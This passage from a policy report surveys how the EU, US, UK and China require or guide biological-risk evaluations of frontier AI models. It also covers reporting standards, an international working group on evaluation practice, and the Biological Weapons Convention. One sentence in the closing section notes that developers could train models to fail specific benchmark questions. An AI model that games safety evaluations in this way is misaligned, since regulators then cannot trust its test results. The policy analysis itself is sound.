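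The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit of its evaluations. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a developer doesn't follow its published framework. A weak framework would be harder to challenge if the developer follows it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety practices and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

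### United Kingdom: government testing by agreement

The UK has no frontier AI statute that obliges developers to evaluate their models. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the institute as the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating the most advanced models. When The Decoder reported that the EU was struggling to get access to Mythos, the institute was the only European authority that had tested the model directly.

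The Commission had the power to fine a company before it had the facilities to test the company's model. The British institute had access to the model but couldn't fine anyone. Its arrangement works only while companies want to cooperate, and it can't force them to act on what it finds.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced the new UK lab on 24 October, with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will start by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement gives it no role in testing companies' models. If the lab later tested models from OpenAI or Anthropic, its reliance on their computing credits would be a conflict of interest.

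Government institutes in several countries also develop guidance together through a network called NAAIMES. Its best-practice guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated evaluations, including multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It doesn't explain how evaluators should build their own tests, which is the harder problem in biology.

### China: detailed tests for other risks

TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. The framework's list of risks includes people using AI to gain knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework isn't legally binding, and its recommendations on testing are general.

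TC260 gives much more exact instructions for testing what chatbots say to the public. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A model that just met both refusal limits would score 0.90 on Youden's J, the statistic for comparing refusal benchmarks. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

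These tests mainly concern content that is politically sensitive, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful. The 2024 document also tells developers to pay attention to the possible use of AI to make biological weapons, but it includes no test of whether a model can help with this. A model could pass every refusal test and still have knowledge useful for making such weapons.

### Duties and instructions compared

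| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Biological risk covered | Duty to evaluate | Instructions on how to evaluate | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | None named in Article 55 | Yes, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Standardised protocols", none of them identified | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | CBRN attacks and accidents | Yes, for signatories | General standards of quality; no biological tasks or pass marks | Independent evaluators, with exemptions; AI Office |
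| NIST draft guidance | Voluntary; second draft from January 2025 | Chemical and biological misuse | No | Overview of methods and an appendix of considerations | Nobody |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Depends on each company's policy | No legal duty | No agreed biological standard | An external auditor |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Expert-level help with biological weapons | Large developers must publish their approach and results | Left to the developer | State attorney general |
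| UK arrangements | No frontier AI statute | Depends on what the institute tests | No | Left to the institute | AI Security Institute, if the company agrees |
| China's governance framework | Not binding; version 2.0 from September 2025 | Knowledge and capabilities related to biological weapons | No | General recommendations | No specific checker |
| China's rules for chatbots | National standard since November 2025 | Mentioned in the 2024 document, with no specific test | Yes, for many public services | Exact question counts and pass marks, mainly for unlawful content | Cyberspace Administration of China |

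## Why regulators share no guidance, and who is trying to write it

Officials in Brussels, Washington and London have no agreed way to judge a biological test result. In 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* that there was "no government guidance" on which risks are most important to evaluate. The EU's Code of Practice has since provided some, naming biological attacks and accidents among the risks that signatories must assess.

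To use a test result, a regulator also needs terms with agreed meanings, a list of details that evaluators must report, methods that experts accept, and a rule for turning the result into a decision. Terms and reporting lists exist in several overlapping versions. Official methods cover only the simplest tests, and the decision rules are too vague to ensure that two officials would apply them the same way.

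### Terms, reports, methods and decisions

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy that sorts biological evaluations of LLMs by method and by subject. The methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. The subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of research or weapons development. Experts from inside and outside the Forum's member companies contributed. The Forum calls the taxonomy preliminary, and its use is voluntary.

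A regulator can at least use the taxonomy to ask whether a "biological evaluation" tested what a model knows or what people achieved with it. The taxonomy is less useful for newer systems. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum concluded that evaluators should test AI agents and biological tools together, and listed the methods for this as future work.

Definitions of even basic terms still vary. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of a dialogue between Chinese, American and other experts, acknowledges that many terms have no globally agreed definition. INHR starts from WHO's definition of biosafety but adds measures against AI hallucination and misaligned outputs that could have serious unintended consequences. It also counts protecting model weights as biosecurity. Under INHR's definition, a "biosafety test" could check whether a model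 invents facts, which has little to do with what most published biosafety tests measure.

Evaluators agree more about what to report. Besides STREAM, they can follow the voluntary advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute. The institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval with almost every score, because two models that get 83 and 87 questions right out of 100 may be equally good.

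Official advice on methods comes mainly from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. It recommends adjusting prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune the model to the questions that determine its score.

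This is sound advice, but good question sets in biology are small, so scores on the questions kept back would be imprecise. If evaluators kept back 25 questions from a set of 100, a score of 50% on those 25 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, twice the margin on the full set. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb.

The network's guidance does not cover agents, safeguard tests or uplift studies, including laboratory trials, and it does not explain how to interpret results. For uplift studies, the network refers evaluators to RAND's unofficial suggestions.

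Companies set the decision rules. The Frontier Model Forum compared those of six members in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and found that nearly all included some version of the same threshold, which a model crosses if it gives people with little scientific expertise significant help towards a biological threat. The Forum acknowledged that the wording is vague, that baselines differ, and that it is unclear what combination of evidence would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

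The rules also differed on which users they covered. If a trial in May 2025 had shown that a model gave PhD biologists some help with a known threat and gave novices none, the model would have reached the "medium" level under Microsoft's rules at the time. It would not have crossed Amazon's threshold, which concerned only non-experts.

### What stands in the way

Methods go out of date faster than governments can agree on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that, at a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025, one pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022. The government network, founded in November 2024, took 20 months to complete its first guidance. Over roughly the same period, the leading models overtook the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test,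 and by August 2026 many of the benchmark tasks that Ellison and colleagues studied were no longer informative.

Regulators also can't endorse a method with much confidence while nobody knows how its scores relate to harm. SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge gradually, with no clear threshold, because a person still has to do the physical work. The lack of a threshold would make a decision rule harder to write even if everyone accepted the tests.

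Secrecy is another obstacle, though some of it is justified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that evaluators publish their research question, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations. They would share detailed threat models and the full methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks, or keep them private. Companies would share private test questions only with developers, evaluators or security officials who need them for a decision.

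The Forum's experts disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation methods, which they use to improve a model's performance. Many favored publication, while others feared it would help people misuse the model. The Forum settled on sharing the details only within trusted networks, so a regulator outside them might see a low score without knowing how hard the testers had tried to raise it. Some experts argued for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders then need the methods to check the claim, and if it is true, an attacker has little to exploit.

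Developers hold most of the evidence. According to SecureBio, companies often decide what outside evaluators may test, and no rule ensures that the companies act on the findings. Most of what companies send the EU's AI Office is confidential, so other governments can't check the reasoning behind the Office's conclusions.

Within a government, the necessary knowledge is usually spread across several bodies. An AI institute may know how to test a model, a health agency knows about disease, and security services know which groups might attempt an attack. Participants at the Federation's meeting described responsibilities as fragmented across agencies, jurisdictions and the private sector. INHR recommends that each government name one technical contact point to connect its security, health and AI institutions, and another to deal with other governments.

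Evaluation methods are also developing in parallel in China, the EU, the UK and the US, with limited technical contact between many of the evaluators, according to NTI. China is not a member of the government network. One contractor partly links the EU and the US. SecureBio (2026) reported in February that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations, after an earlier award from CAISI in the US. This could make European and American tests more alike, though they might also miss the same risks.

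Governments could remove some of these obstacles by agreeing to appoint contact points, share reports in confidence and require developers to disclose more. Unsettled validity is probably the hardest to remove, because an agreement can't establish what a benchmark score shows about what a person could do in a laboratory.

### Two evaluators, one model

In a hypothetical example of what better reporting could achieve, two evaluators give the same model the same 400 questions on laboratory troubleshooting and reach opposite findings.

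| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | High | Max |
| Tools | None | Web search and analysis software |
| Expert baseline | Virologists answering in their own speciality | Biologists from other specialities |
| Experts' score | 50% | 35% |
| Model's score | 42% | 58% |
| Published finding | Below expert level | Above expert level |

With 400 questions, each of the model's scores has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the random choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap. If the evaluators publish only their findings, a regulator might conclude that one of them made a mistake or that the developer changed the model between the tests.

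If both evaluators report the reasoning setting and the tools, a third can run the two missing combinations. If the model scores 48% at the max setting without tools and 50% at the high setting with them, moving from high to max adds six points without tools and eight with them. Tools add eight points at the high setting and ten at max. Together, the setting and the tools account for the whole gap between the two original scores.

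The baselines matter just as much. Evaluator B ran the model with tools and maximum reasoning, and its score of 58% beat both groups of experts. Evaluator A ran a plainer version, and its score of 42% would have counted as above expert level only against B's biologists, who were working outside their speciality and got 35%. Once both reports describe their experts, a regulator can see that the results don't conflict.

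The evaluators could still disagree about what to conclude. They might disagree about the threat model, with A arguing that a typical novice would never set up the tools and B that an attacker with months to prepare certainly would. They might also disagree about whether written answers to these questions predict laboratory performance, which only a separate study could settle.

Two regulators who agreed on all of this might still act differently. One might require stronger safeguards as soon as a model outperforms specialists on written tests, because it considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm. The other might wait for a laboratory trial because it is more concerned about burdening legitimate research. A complete reporting template would make this choice visible, but the regulators would still have to make it.

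### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

NTI and Concordia AI launched their working group on evaluation practice in August 2026 to address problems of this kind. According to NTI, the group includes experts from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that develop or run biological evaluations. SecureBio gives technical advice. Participants join by invitation, the membership list is private, and participants may not attribute remarks to one another or to each other's organisations.

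The group will study when two results are comparable, which capabilities matter for biological risk, and how valid and reliable published methods are. It will also specify what further evidence someone needs before using a capability test, a safeguard test or an uplift study in a decision about a model. Its work covers general-purpose models, biological AI models and combinations of them. It focuses on deliberate misuse, so tests for accident risk will probably get less attention.

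NTI expects the first products to include a research agenda, a taxonomy of evaluations and a shared reporting template. The taxonomy would build on existing ones, including the Forum's, and add what each type of result can establish. The group also plans an exercise in which participants all use the same finding to decide about safeguards, deployment and release. If participants disagree, the organisers will try to establish whether they read the evidence differently, made different assumptions about attackers and deployment, or applied different decision rules. A template can't solve this part of the two-evaluator problem, and nobody else appears to have planned such an exercise.

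Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only at a high level. They can't share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, private test questions or biological protocols. These limits probably make it easier for Chinese and American organisations to take part. They also prevent the group from examining the private tests that developers often rely on most, so at best it can point out what is missing from the published descriptions of them.

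The working group will not test or certify models, audit companies or decide on releases, and its conventions will be voluntary. Its influence will depend on whether evaluators adopt the conventions and regulators begin to ask for them. This can be slow. Teran reported for NTI in 2024 that experts from an earlier group, meeting that October, had already stressed the need for standardised ways to evaluate AI models.

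The group's independence is another difficulty. SecureBio built several of the methods that the group will probably assess, and because the membership list is unpublished, outsiders can't tell how many other participants will be judging their own work. The group could reduce this problem by stating whether each method's designers took part in reviewing it.

### Governments and the Biological Weapons Convention

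The government network has one advantage: its members can ask their own institutes to follow its guidance, although it isn't binding. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July meeting in Seoul, where members discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. They plan further guidance, particularly on agents. That would bring the guidance closer to the biological tests that matter most today, but AISI does not mention plans for guidance specific to biology.

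The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has many more member countries, including China and Russia. It prohibits biological weapons but has no standing scientific body to advise its members. The International Science Council (ISC, 2025) notes that members have relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations. The ISC proposes a permanent advisory mechanism that would serve all members, whatever their scientific resources. A country without an AI institute could then get help understanding a test result.

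The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) reports on a trial of the idea, a simulated meeting in Trieste where experts from all five UN regional groups considered AI's benefits and risks for biosecurity.

In December 2025, INHR also recommended that governments consider an expert mechanism for the convention. It called for shared practices for evaluations that cover AI models, robotics and other tools together, and for governments to require the most important safety tests. Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including universities or research centres in China, Russia, India and the US. No government did, so the recommendations are not binding. The range of endorsers suggests that experts from rival countries can agree on the general aims.

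Diplomats have found agreement harder. A working group on strengthening the convention ended its seventh session in December 2025 without adopting a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). In August 2026, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, helped to hold talks on a lasting advisory mechanism (UNIDIR, 2026). The working group is due to meet next on 7–11 December, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. It must report to a review conference in 2027, and CBW Events (2026) counted only ten working days left, including the August session.

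Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls appeals for an international agreement to control AI's use in making biological weapons "disconnected from reality". This objection applies more to a treaty that limits AI than to a panel of scientists, which could give advice without restricting any country's models. But all the convention's members would still have to accept the panel, and its advice would not oblige a company to test anything.

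### Should regulators set standards now?

The case for caution is that an early standard could keep a weak method in use. If a regulator had made WMDP the official test in 2024 and set a pass mark, it would now be relying on a benchmark that barely distinguishes between the best models. Developers could also have trained their models to fail its specific questions. Canada's AI safety institute warns that overly rigid reporting may encourage this kind of gaming or hold back better methods.

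A standard could also favour whatever is easiest to measure. The government network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards abilities a machine can score and away from those they care about. A biological standard written today would probably rely heavily on question sets, since few laboratory trials exist.

SecureBio, by contrast, argues for standards. Without them, each company largely decides for itself which biological capabilities to offer and to whom, and results from different companies or years are hard to compare. When officials do intervene, they have to improvise. During the dispute over the cyberattack risks of Anthropic's Fable model, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio argues that a similarly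 improvised response to a biological risk would be more dangerous because the warning signs are harder to interpret. SecureBio has an interest in the outcome because it builds the kind of tests that standards would require, but the Fable episode supports its point about improvisation.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because some requirements are less likely than others to lock in a bad choice. A requirement to report the reasoning setting, the tools and the expert baseline would not become harmful when a better benchmark appeared, and it would make today's results easier to reinterpret later. Regulators could therefore adopt a short list of reporting fields now and add to it as systems change.

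Guidance on methods requires more caution. A regulator could approve a benchmark for a year at a time and withdraw it once the leading models' scores clustered near the top. Before replacing it, evaluators could run the old and new tests on the same models to keep track of the trend. This would cost more than keeping one test, and developers would be less certain of the next year's requirements.

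Waiting is least realistic for decision rules, because someone decides how much evidence is enough each time a company releases a model, whether or not they write the rule down. A provisional rule could state which results would trigger more testing, which would require stronger safeguards, and when the regulator would review these criteria. Governments would also have to decide who has the authority to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, a question SecureBio leaves to policymakers.
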